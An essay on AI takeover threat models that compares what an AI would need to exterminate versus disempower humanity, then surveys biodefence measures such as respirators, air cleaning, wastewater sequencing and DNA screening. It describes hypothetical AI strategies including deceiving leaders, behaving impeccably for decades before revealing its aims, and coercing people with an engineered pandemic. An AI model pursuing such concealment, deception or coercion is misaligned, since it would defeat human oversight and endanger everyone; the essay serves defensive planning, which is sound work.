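# Defences against AI extermination, AI disempowerment, or both: what each measure stops and how to divide the effort

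## What exterminating and disempowering humanity each require of an AI

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Many researchers worry that such a system, if it were much more capable than present ones, could take power away from humanity. They usually imagine either that the AI kills everybody or that people survive but never again decide their civilisation's future.

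An AI would need different abilities to exterminate humanity than to disempower it, and a defence against one may be useless against the other. For example, a sealed shelter could keep a few thousand people alive through a pandemic, but it would not stop an AI from running the government outside. Proposed defences include protection against engineered disease, tighter security around data centres, manual backups for essential services and limits on robots. Money and skilled staff are scarce, so it matters which outcome each defence hinders. A defence hinders an outcome if it raises the level of ability an AI would need to cause it (the capability threshold), lowers an attack's chance of success, or leaves people able to recover.

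### Extermination, disempowerment and takeover

Extermination means killing all humans, or so many that the species cannot recover. Disempowerment leaves most or all humans alive but permanently takes away their ability to direct their own future. In a takeover, a misaligned AI gains effectively all power, whether or not it kills people in the process, so a takeover can end in either outcome.

Public debate often conflates extermination and disempowerment. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), people who quote a "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, differ in what they count. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes these three outcomes and points out that avoiding one does not guarantee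 avoiding the others.

Disempowerment is harder to define than extermination. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three things that people might suffer. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power that can make people do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach who trains a team with its consent and for its good has power over the players but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and the company of others. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's collective influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

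Humanity could be disenfranchised without being dominated or incapacitated. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. In this scenario, nobody need go hungry or take orders from a machine, yet humanity has no say in most of what civilisation becomes. Disempowerment is permanent disenfranchisement, so a temporary period of machine rule would not qualify. Domination and incapacitation may well accompany it, and would matter a great deal to the people living through them, but disempowerment requires neither.

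Bales shows that AI systems can gain power without humans losing it, and that the argument to the contrary confuses two meanings of "power". Power over other people is always somebody's loss, but power to get things done need not be. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and leave everyone else better off. An AI that gathers money, machines and technology therefore disempowers people only if its way of gathering or using them takes something away from humans. Bales thinks this is most likely for an AI with "broadly-scoped" goals, which cover long periods and large scales, so that more resources are always useful. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether future systems will have such goals, and considers the existing arguments that they will speculative.

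Some cases fall between extermination and disempowerment. In Clymer's fictional story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, an AI releases engineered diseases until only 3 percent of people remain alive. Human recruits work for the AI until robots can replace them. It then houses the survivors comfortably in glass domes, where they have no say in anything that happens outside. Three percent of the world's population is roughly 240 million people, far more than the species needs to recover its numbers, so this is not extermination. It also doesn't fit the usual picture of disempowerment, in which most people live.

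The attack in this case is of a kind that might have killed everyone, and good protection against disease would have blunted it. But the survivors are disempowered, which measures that only keep people alive would not have prevented. *Extinction Attacks*, an essay on the strategic drawbacks of such plans, treats extinction and near-extinction attacks as one category because both rely on the same means and aim to put humanity in a position from which it cannot recover relative to the AI. That might take far fewer deaths than 97 percent. A war that halved the population could be enough, if the AI then built up its strength faster than the survivors rebuilt theirs.

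### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the think tank RAND, examines the narrower question of whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They did not count a collapse of society as extinction. They examined nuclear war, disease and global warming, three dangers commonly seen as threats to the species.

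The team found no plausible route to extinction through nuclear war. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI could launch them all, humanity is too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone, there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes several ways the report considers that AI might get the weapons fired: a government might put AI into its chain of nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or it might gain unauthorised control. However the weapons were fired, the war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive.

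Disease came closer to being a plausible means of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and the team estimated that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. They concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100 percent lethality. But communities would isolate themselves as the pandemic spread, and the AI would have to reach them or kill them in some other way. The team could neither determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

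The team's best candidate for a counterexample was heating the planet. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move, as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a quantity of these gases smaller than the mass of plastic people make each year could leave no habitable place on Earth. As quoted in The Sociable, the team calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

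Each of these findings covers only one method, and the authors recognise that a capable attacker might combine several. A disease would not need to be quite as lethal if other weapons struck the places where people survived. They also warn that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. A few thousand survivors may be enough in theory, but only if little else goes wrong for a long time.

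From the three scenarios the team drew four things that an exterminating AI must have:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. a way to keep itself running once nobody is left to maintain it;
4. enough skill at persuasion or deceit to get people's help, and to hide the attack until it is too late to stop.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. But Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build a system with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

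The arithmetic of numbers and distance is the strongest part of the study, since it applies to any attacker, and the choice of methods is weaker. Critics object that the authors gave no reason why an AI far more capable than they are should keep to three methods humans already know, and a search through known methods cannot rule out an unknown one. This objection weakens the second, third and fourth requirements less, because an AI would have to obtain its weapon, keep people from intervening, and keep its own machines running afterwards, whatever weapon it used.

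### Surviving without human workers

The two outcomes differ most in whether the AI must be able to operate without people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls this ability self-sufficiency in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. A self-sufficient population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, mines, factories and robots behind them, could go on making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. An AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would destroy itself too. At the start of 2026, Cotra judged that AI systems clearly lacked the abilities needed for self-sufficiency.

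*Extinction Attacks* argues that the AI would have to take over power generation and the electrical grid within hours or days. After perhaps a few years, a large part of its chips would have degraded beyond repair, and by then it would need to have rebuilt a supply chain that now employs a large workforce in many countries. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, adds that an AI could not be confident of managing all this, and would be risking its own survival, unless it had tested the skills first. Some people think these difficulties are exaggerated. They argue that well-kept chips last for decades, that an AI could scavenge very large numbers of them, and that crude robots could rebuild slowly. If they are right, the later stages would be easier, but the AI would still need enough robots on the first day to keep the electricity on.

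Forecasts of when AI could be self-sufficient differ enormously. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Lee stresses that robots fall far short of human hands in dexterity, durability and cost, and that much of the knowledge used in chip factories has never been written down. Cotra expects AI companies to train systems on those tasks because automating them would be profitable, and thinks very capable AI might do without today's kind of robots.

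Cotra and Lee also discuss a weaker milestone, which matters more for comparing extermination with disempowerment. An AI might direct human workers through cameras and earpieces before robots could replace them. Lee thinks this could be possible in theory a decade or more earlier, although the people involved would have to accept it, and Lee hopes they would not. Cotra asks whether thousands of workers might be enough, alongside millions of robots, while Lee suspects the AI would need tens of millions, spread across the many places where mines and cables need workers. An AI in the position Lee describes could not exterminate humanity without losing workers it needs, but it might still rule.

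### What disempowerment requires

To rule people rather than exterminate them, an AI would need lasting control of force, infrastructure and decisions. It would need obedient soldiers or machines that could defeat any attempt to restore human government. The infrastructure it controlled would have to include the electricity and computing on which it runs and the services on which people depend. It would also have to make the real choices of armies, governments and large companies, even if people still signed the orders. Sienicki and Sienicki define disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic means left of restoring their influence.

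An AI could disempower humanity by force or gradually. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, argues that AI systems would not need to be far cleverer than people to win a conflict with them, if enough systems of roughly human ability coordinated and gathered enough resources. *Extinction Attacks* describes a slower route, in which an AI behaves impeccably for several decades while people give it more and more authority, and shows its real aims only once nobody can remove it. Delegating authority in this way is not yet disempowerment as long as people can revise the arrangement or replace the system, and know that they may need to, because they have lost nothing permanently.

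| Requirement | For extermination | For disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Everyone's death, or an aim whose pursuit kills everyone | Power, as an end in itself or as a means |
| Control of physical systems | Yes, enough to kill | Yes, enough to coerce people and keep the AI running |
| Persuasion and concealment | Until nobody can stop the attack | Until nobody can remove the AI |
| Operation without human labour | Yes | No, if enough people work for it |
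| Reaching isolated survivors | Yes, or leaving too few to recover | Only those who could challenge it |
| Lasting control over living people | No | Yes |

Both outcomes require an AI to have control of physical systems and the ability to persuade or conceal, so denying it these protects against both. The requirements in the last three rows differ between the two outcomes, so a defence that targets one of them is likely to help against only one outcome.

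### Whether killing or ruling is easier

The argument that disempowerment is easier than extermination is that an AI would not have to hunt down the last isolated communities or run a chip industry by itself. Conquerors also don't normally kill most of the people they conquer. Critics of the RAND study cite the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of a country of 9 million, or roughly one death per 8,000 people. The example shows that a country can surrender after relatively few deaths, but it is weaker evidence about whether control can last. The occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years because there were armies the occupiers did not control. An AI that meant to rule permanently would have to leave no armies outside its control.

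In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, takes the opposite view. He argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. To prevent that without killing anyone, the first AI would need a surveillance system that caught every attempt, even as clever humans tried to subvert it. Soares thinks killing them would be easier. In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, accepts that a weak AI might find it hard to protect itself from humans without killing them. But he thinks this hardly applies to a very powerful AI, which could make itself safe from humanity with a tiny share of its resources. Another commenter adds that such a civilisation could assign several superintelligent AI police officers to every living person using almost none of its resources.

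Bales suggests that even this may be more control than an AI needs. Governments already keep individuals away from some dangerous technologies without running their lives, and an AI might remove the human threat by restricting access to a few such technologies. Bales also doubts that the temptation to rule people lasts. It is strongest in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where an AI can overpower humans but still gains from their labour or has something to fear from them. An AI below that zone is too weak to dominate people, and one above it has little reason to. Even inside the zone, trade might serve the AI better than force, since people who are attacked fight back and may find allies among other AI systems.

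However, an AI's indifference to human labour is little comfort. The bleakest case in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future. A ruler that lives off people's work has a reason to keep them alive, but loses that reason once machines do the work better.

Disempowering humanity probably requires less of an AI than exterminating it, because the AI can still rely on human labour. Doing without that labour may be the last ability an AI acquires. The exception is an AI that can destroy on a vast scale but cannot yet police the survivors. Mass killing may be the most practical way for such an AI to gain power, as it is in Clymer's story, but the AI would still have to spare or replace the people who keep its machines running.

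The comparison so far assumes that the AI attacks while humanity can still resist. Critics of RAND's study object that it should instead consider an AI that has already taken control. Such an AI would not need a weapon that killed everyone at once. It could use any means, over any length of time, and order some people to help kill others, as human regimes have done with quite simple technology. The number of people and the remoteness of some of them, which protect humanity in RAND's analysis, would then matter much less, because nobody could stop the AI from trying repeatedly.

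This is a good objection to using RAND's findings as reassurance about AI in general. It is also a reason to rate defences against takeover more highly, since they close off this slower route to extermination. But it doesn't explain why an AI would kill people after taking over. Fear of people was one of the main reasons to kill them, and an AI in secure control has little to fear from them. The remaining danger is that an AI that held all power would be indifferent to people and could wipe them out as a side effect of something else. RAND's first requirement, that extinction is plausible only if an actor intends it, therefore looks too strict, though it seems reasonable while people can intervene.

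### How many people a takeover would kill

No data exist on AI takeovers, so any figure for the deaths they would cause is a judgement. Ryan Greenblatt gives one of the more detailed sets of figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, about 50 percent of living people die in expectation, and the chance of extinction is about 25 percent. Extinction here means that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years.

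Most of that 25 percent comes from indifference. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere, and Greenblatt gives extinction by this route a 15 percent chance. Takeover itself, including killing people who might threaten the AI's hold on power, adds about 5 percentage points. An active wish to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing, adds about 4. In the remaining three-quarters of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points to the expected death toll.

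The figures are no higher because even a very slight preference for human survival could be enough for an AI to keep humans alive. Doing so would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Greenblatt puts the chance that such a preference exists at about 85 percent, whether the AI holds it for its own reasons or because some other power would reward it. He puts the chance that it would not be enough at about 20 percent, since a competitive race between AI systems could override it or the AI might never get round to acting on it. Together these give a chance of roughly 70 percent that a small motive is present and sufficient. That estimate depends on the 85 percent, which Soares would reject. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that making an AI care even a tiny bit about humans is almost as hard as the whole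 problem of alignment.

In one published reply to Greenblatt, expected deaths given a takeover come to about 89 percent of humanity. The reasoning is that intermediate death tolls are unlikely, because people who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, and would then either win or give the AI a reason to kill the rest. Hospitals, armies and power grids also keep death rates down until they fail, and then the rates can jump. The reply gives a 29 percent chance that almost everyone dies, an 8 percent chance that between 1 and 99 percent do, and a 63 percent chance that fewer than 1 percent do. Those figures cover all futures, including ones without a takeover. If the first two outcomes are the takeovers, and about half of humanity dies in the second, expected deaths given a takeover are (29 + 4) / 37, or about 89 percent.

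The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The reply's 29 percent includes futures in which an AI keeps a tiny remnant of humanity alive in something like a zoo, while Greenblatt's 25 percent is for extinction. Clymer's story, in which 97 percent of people die, falls in the middle group of outcomes that the reply describes as improbable. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, expects weaker AI systems to kill a larger share of people, and thinks moderate disagreement over the figures should change little in practice. Both estimates suggest that, given a takeover, neither outcome is so unlikely that a defender can ignore it.

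### Sorting the defences

Since no one can measure these probabilities, it is easier to judge a defence by which steps of an attack it blocks than by a forecast of the result. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend breaking each path to catastrophe into transitions. They argue that blocking an essential transition lowers the risk from that path, but that the effect on overall risk is unknown until someone has examined the other paths. Three questions apply this approach to any given measure.

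- Which step of which attack does the measure block?
- Could the attack succeed without that step?
- Does the measure still work after the first blow?

The second question helps avoid overrating a defence. A measure may hinder extermination by stopping an AI from reaching isolated survivors, yet make it no harder for an AI to rule humanity. The third matters because an attack could disable both the defences and the people who run them. A plan that relies on working telephones, government and hospitals may be useful before an attack but useless a week later.

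Limits on the most potent heat-trapping gases, which Vermeer recommends, show how the test works. They block a manufacturing step that one kind of attack needs to succeed. But an AI trying to kill everyone could use disease instead, and one that wanted only to rule would have no use for the gases. The limits would also come too late once the gases were in the air, because the heating would continue for centuries. They therefore hinder only one route to extermination, if they take effect in time, and do nothing against disempowerment.

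## Protection against engineered pandemics

Biodefence means preventing, detecting, blocking and treating disease that someone causes deliberately. Isolated communities might escape a pandemic, as RAND's team noted, but many more people would survive if a new disease could not spread. Respirators, air filters and germ-killing lamps might stop the spread, and they work on almost any airborne pathogen, while vaccines and most drugs work only on the agents they were designed for.

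### Why general defences suit a clever attacker

Planners can prepare for pandemics by listing the viruses and bacteria that might cause one, ranking them by risk and developing vaccines and drugs for the worst. Snyder-Beattie (2025), in *The Four Pillars*, accepts that this works well against natural disease but says it "seems ultimately doomed against a determined adversary". Nobody can know that such a list is complete; until recently, most would have left out mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that might infect people, animals and plants. An attacker can also alter a listed agent so that the prepared treatment fails, as the Soviet weapons programme tried to do. Founders Pledge's *SecureBio*, a charity evaluation, adds that intelligent attackers adapt their strategy to specific defences.

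Even a new pathogen has to enter the body to do harm. The lungs are the hardest route to block because they have a large surface and people cannot stop breathing for long. Wealthy countries have largely eliminated waterborne epidemics but still suffer respiratory pandemics. A barrier that stops airborne particles therefore blocks the most dangerous route, even if nobody knows what the particles are.

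Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the cornerstone of defence is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. In Kaelber's view, present AI tools help moderately skilled people change existing viruses but cannot invent new ones from scratch. Attackers also still need materials from the biology supply chain.

That is a reasonable view of human attackers in the next few years, but it is less reassuring about an AI able to exterminate humanity, which would have to be far more capable than the tools Kaelber describes. In any case, respirators and filters work against known viruses too. Their main disadvantage is that they give no immunity, so people must keep using them until the danger passes or a vaccine arrives.

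### Respirators

A respirator's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. A factor of 100 means 1 percent of particles get through. *The Four Pillars* compares five kinds of equipment, with costs per day based on six months of use.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 |
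| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 |
| Elastomeric half-face respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 |
| Powered respirator with a fan | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $5–15 |
| Full suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–10,000 | $50–100 |

Snyder-Beattie favours elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. They keep for more than ten years in storage, and one set of filters can last six months. If the respirators also filter exhaled air, the protection multiplies. When an infected person and a healthy person both wear masks that let through one particle in 100, only one particle in 10,000 reaches the healthy person. Snyder-Beattie thinks this might stop even the most transmissible disease that human breath could carry. If the infected person's mask has a valve that releases exhaled air unfiltered,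 the healthy person is protected only by their own mask, which lets through one particle in 100.

Not everybody would need a respirator. Estimates of how many Americans must leave home to keep power, water, hospitals and other critical services running range from 12 million to 45 million. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. The strategy proposes that the US stockpile 30 million by the end of 2027 for under $500 million, and that workers receive them within 24 hours of an emergency. That is less than $17 each, below the usual price range, so the plan depends on cheaper production. Some overseas manufacturers already claim to make them for under $5.

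The plan also assumes that people wear respirators properly. Snyder-Beattie expects them to if infection means certain death. That behaviour is plausible once the danger is obvious, but not while a disease is spreading without symptoms. People also have to take their respirators off to eat and sleep, so they need somewhere with clean air.

### Clean air and sealed buildings

High-efficiency (HEPA) filters trap at least 99.97 percent of the particles in the air a fan pushes through them, even at the particle size that is hardest to catch. The air in the room does not become that clean, because an infected person keeps adding particles. In a well-mixed room, the particle level settles where particles are removed as fast as they are added. If ordinary ventilation replaces the air twice an hour and a filter adds the equivalent of eight more changes, removal is five times faster and the level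 falls by 80 percent.

Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light with a wavelength of around 222 nanometres, which damages the genetic material of microbes. It penetrates skin and eyes much less than the light of older germicidal lamps, so people can stay in the room. The vapour of triethylene glycol, a chemical used in natural gas processing, also seems to kill pathogens in air and on surfaces and to be safe to breathe, but Snyder-Beattie wants more studies of its safety and effectiveness. US factories already make enough triethylene glycol each year to treat all the country's industrial floorspace continuously.

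The evidence from real buildings is thin. No instrument can measure live, infectious pathogens in the air in real time, and researchers struggle to control for office workers' contacts elsewhere. Experiments that tried to transmit disease deliberately were too small to produce enough infections. This uncertainty holds back spending, as does the question of who should pay. Far-UVC lamps are still expensive, and a building's owner pays for them while everyone inside benefits. Outside hospitals, most users so far are hobbyists, early adopters and academic laboratories.

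Cleaning the air that people share may not be enough if a pathogen survives in dust, soil or water. Buildings then need to be sealed, with fans that push in filtered air so that any leaks blow outwards. Hospital cleanrooms and military vehicles use this method. David Vetter, a boy born with almost no immune system, lived for 12 years in a sterile room and plastic enclosure. Finland and Switzerland have enough shelters for all their citizens, designed to withstand biological attack, but these would hold only about 0.2 percent of the world's population.

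*The Four Pillars* calls for instructions that would let a randomly chosen group retrofit a building within two weeks, using existing or stockpiled materials. The retrofit should cut the group's exposure to pathogens by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The group might, for example, make filters from household insulation and blow air through them with a furnace fan. Nobody has yet shown that ordinary people could do this, and the strategy budgets $5–10 million a year to find out. People sheltering in such buildings would still need others to go out in respirators to supply food, power and water.

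### When an outbreak stops: a worked example

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. As an illustration, suppose a new airborne disease starts with an R of 6, so one case leads to 6 more, then 36, then 216.

- Eighty percent of people wear a respirator whenever they might meet the disease, and the other 20 percent never do. The respirators block 99 percent of particles in each direction.
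- Half of all transmission happens in buildings with filters or lamps, which remove 80 percent of infectious particles there.
- The risk of infection is proportional to the number of particles a person inhales.

Suppose an infected person wears no respirator and would normally infect six others. On average, 4.8 of the six wear respirators, which prevent nearly all of those infections. The other 1.2 catch the disease and, because they don't wear respirators either, pass it on at the same rate. R falls to about 1.2, and the outbreak keeps growing slowly. Air cleaning prevents 80 percent of half the transmission, or 40 percent of the total, which multiplies R by 0.6. With both measures, R is 6 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the outbreak shrinks.

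| Starting R | People wearing respirators | Air cleaning | Resulting R | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None | No | 6 | Grows |
| 6 | None | Yes | 3.6 | Grows |
| 6 | 80% | No | 1.2 | Grows |
| 6 | 80% | Yes | 0.72 | Dies out |
| 6 | 60% | Yes | 1.44 | Grows |
| 10 | 80% | Yes | 1.2 | Grows |

At an R of 0.72, each case present when the measures begin leads to about 2.6 more before the outbreak ends. Starting early therefore saves many lives, even though the measures work equally well later.

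Uptake matters much more than mask quality. If the respirators blocked only 90 percent of particles each way, R without air cleaning would rise from 1.20 to 1.25, whereas raising uptake from 80 to 90 percent would halve R from 1.20 to 0.6. With air cleaning, at least 72 percent of people must wear respirators for the outbreak to die out. R also depends on whether the same people always go unmasked. If everyone wore a respirator 80 percent of the time, at random, R would fall to about 0.26 even without air cleaning, because an unmasked person would usually meet masked people. A group that never wears respirators can keep the disease spreading among its own members.

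The same filter stops both of two airborne diseases released together, so adding the second does not halve the protection. But the attacker needs only one to get through, and these measures fail against any agent that has a starting R above 8.3 or spreads by a route other than air. Each person's total risk also grows with the number of diseases, so someone with a 5 percent chance of catching each of five diseases has a 23 percent chance of catching at least one. A combined attack is harder to stop with vaccines than with filters, because each disease may need its own vaccine.

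The example overstates the protection because it leaves out unprotected contact at home, where people eat and sleep together. It also assumes that the equipment is ready and that people know they need it.

### Early warning and the race with a vaccine

A disease that spread widely before it caused serious symptoms could make a large stockpile of respirators useless, because nobody would put them on in time. HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it in the 1980s, because severe illness typically begins eight to ten years after infection. An airborne disease with a long period without serious symptoms would be much more dangerous.

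Testing sewage can give early warning of an outbreak because infected people shed traces of most pathogens into it, whether or not they feel ill. The US National Wastewater Surveillance System, set up in 2020, tests samples from 500 to 600 sites and can detect a rise in infections days before clinics do. But it detects only the pathogens it tests for, which are COVID-19, influenza A and the respiratory virus RSV, plus measles, H5N1 bird flu and mpox at about 80 percent of sites. BioWatch, an older federal programme that tests city air for listed agents, takes up to 36 hours to give a result. It has run more than 7 million tests and reported 149 detections, all of naturally occurring organisms.

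Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, and software identifies the organisms it came from, so this method could reveal an agent nobody had thought to test for. By November 2025, SecureBio, a US non-profit, was sequencing wastewater from 31 sites in 19 cities and had detected measles in Hawaii and West Nile virus in Missouri. Laboratories can sequence swabs or blood in the same way, but if they sample only patients, the warning will not come until people feel ill enough to seek care.

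Snyder-Beattie's target is to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, that means noticing it when about 0.1 percent of people, or 8 million, have caught it, because ten more doublings over the next 30 days would reach everyone. At that rate, each week of delay multiplies the number of infections by five. Snyder-Beattie estimates that initial programmes could meet the target for less than about $100 million a year.

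In the same simple model, an epidemic spreads too fast for vaccines to be the first line of defence. Starting from one case, it would infect 0.1 percent of the world's population by about day 69 and everyone by day 99, after 33 doublings. Real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, but an attacker could also start one in many places at once.

The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days to authorise, faster than any before it, and its designers could draw on two decades of research into related viruses. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time to 100 days for a familiar kind of virus, and suggests 200 to 300 days for an unfamiliar one. In the unchecked outbreak above, even the 100-day vaccine would arrive about 70 days after nearly everyone had caught the disease. If respirators and clean air had already pushed R below 1, the vaccine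 could still protect most of the population.

One way to shorten the wait is to give people the genetic instructions for an antibody, so that their own cells make it. This avoids the difficult search for a vaccine that provokes the right immune response. Moderna tested this in people with an antibody against the chikungunya virus, and published results in 2021. The antibody's level in the blood took 69 days to fall by half. But someone must still find an antibody that disables the new pathogen, and the pathogen may evolve to escape it. The virus that causes COVID-19 eventually escaped every authorised treatment based on a single antibody.

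### Stopping an attack before release

Screening of DNA orders happens before an outbreak, so it doesn't delay the response to one. DNA synthesis companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and may also check who the customer is. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists will not be enough if novel organisms become easy to design. Researchers have shown that AI-designed variants of known proteins could get past screening software, and then helped to fix this weakness.

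Software that predicted what a new protein does would be a better filter, but in 2025 it was not accurate enough. In *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, Feldman and Feldman (2025) tested three leading prediction tools on 13 well-documented pairs of viral and human proteins that bind to each other. The tools missed 30 to 50 percent of the pairs, even though many were in their training data. None recognised any of four mutated versions of the COVID-19 spike protein that laboratory experiments had shown to bind. Feldman and Feldman conclude that governments should invest in responding quickly, with factories that can switch to emergency production within days. Their test covers only one possible kind of filter, so it does not show that screening customers and orders is useless.

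Practical laboratory skill is another obstacle for attackers. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of virology laboratory tasks. Of the participants with access to leading AI models, 5.2 percent finished, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the trial tested novices using models from 2025, it provides little evidence about what experts could do with today's systems.

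In August 2026 RAND published nine strategies against AI-enabled biological attack. It considered only events about ten times as bad as COVID-19 or worse, and concentrated on preventing a release. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the strategies have four aims:

- managing access to dangerous information, for example by letting only legitimate scientists see the most sensitive biological data;
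- keeping attackers from the materials they need;
- detecting signs of misuse early;
- deterring people from trying, partly by being visibly prepared for an outbreak.

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains why RAND wants safeguards to overlap. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker. A state can usually get around such controls, but it has more to lose and is easier to deter. AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies might each see only a faint warning sign that would become clear if they pooled their information. Several defences weaken if the United States acts alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build.

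Unlike people or governments using AI to engineer a pandemic, a misaligned AI acting for itself cannot catch the disease. It might also have a state's skill without fearing retaliation. But it would still need laboratories, materials and someone or something to handle them, so controls on materials are likely to be more useful against it than deterrence.

### Plans and money

*The Four Pillars* proposes protective equipment, hardened buildings, detection and medical countermeasures. Its author thinks that less than $1 billion could provide widespread protection from the first three by the end of 2027. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, written for the training organisation BlueDot Impact, propose a similar scheme with the layers delay, detect, withstand and combat. They worry that AI helps attackers faster than defenders, because physical defences improve more slowly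 than software. Snyder-Beattie is more optimistic about detection, arguing that recognising a dangerous agent should be easier than designing one. Both views could be right, since detection could improve without any increase in stockpiles of respirators.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall and McQuade, Harvard's Belfer Center, August 2026) argues that an attacker who expects a biological weapon to achieve little is less likely to use it. Its recommendations for the United States include compulsory DNA screening based on what a sequence does, a national monitoring network that uses metagenomic sequencing, and a trust fund that releases money automatically in an emergency. The government would also have standing arrangements to call on private laboratories and factories, much as it can call on civilian airliners in wartime. The report also calls for fielding protective equipment quickly,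 as well as tests, treatments and vaccines.

Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies will provide computing and model credits, access to models and technical support rather than cash. The announcement named no director, site, start date or period for spending the £100 million. The government set aside another £65 million to develop countermeasures against pathogens, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng).

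The lab's first two tasks are to detect threats earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments. Neither would put in place the respirators and air-cleaning equipment needed to protect people until a vaccine is ready.

In the United States, *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, July 2026) made AI one of its technology priorities, but federal funding has been unpredictable. For 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting $361 million, or about 36 percent, from BARDA, which funds emergency vaccines and drugs, and $100 million from Project BioShield, which buys the finished products. It also proposed halving the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Congress rejected nearly all of these cuts and slightly raised funding for BARDA and BioShield. Separately, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., withdrew $500 million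 from BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines.

More money would not necessarily buy general defences. After the anthrax letters of 2001, US biodefence spending rose from about $700 million to $4 billion in a year and peaked at nearly $8 billion in 2005. Much of the money went on anthrax. A congressional investigation in 2021 found that nearly half the budget of the national emergency stockpile had gone on one anthrax vaccine for a decade.

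### Biodefence against threats and coercion

Biodefence can protect against disempowerment as well as extermination, because an AI could use disease to take power without killing everyone. One published critique of RAND's work on safeguards describes a scenario in which an AI kills 1 percent of the world's population, about 80 million people, and then frightens the rest into submission. The survivors would be disempowered if they could never reverse their surrender.

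An AI can coerce people with a pandemic only if the first attack succeeds, people believe the AI can repeat it, and they expect obedience to spare them. Good biodefence makes the first two less likely. Suppose the disease in the worked example kills everyone it infects, and the measures begin when 8 million people have caught it. About 29 million people would die, or 0.36 percent of the world's population. If the measures began a week later, about 144 million would die, or 1.8 percent. A defence that easily prevents extinction could therefore still fail to prevent a devastating first attack, and the death toll depends heavily on how soon the measures begin.

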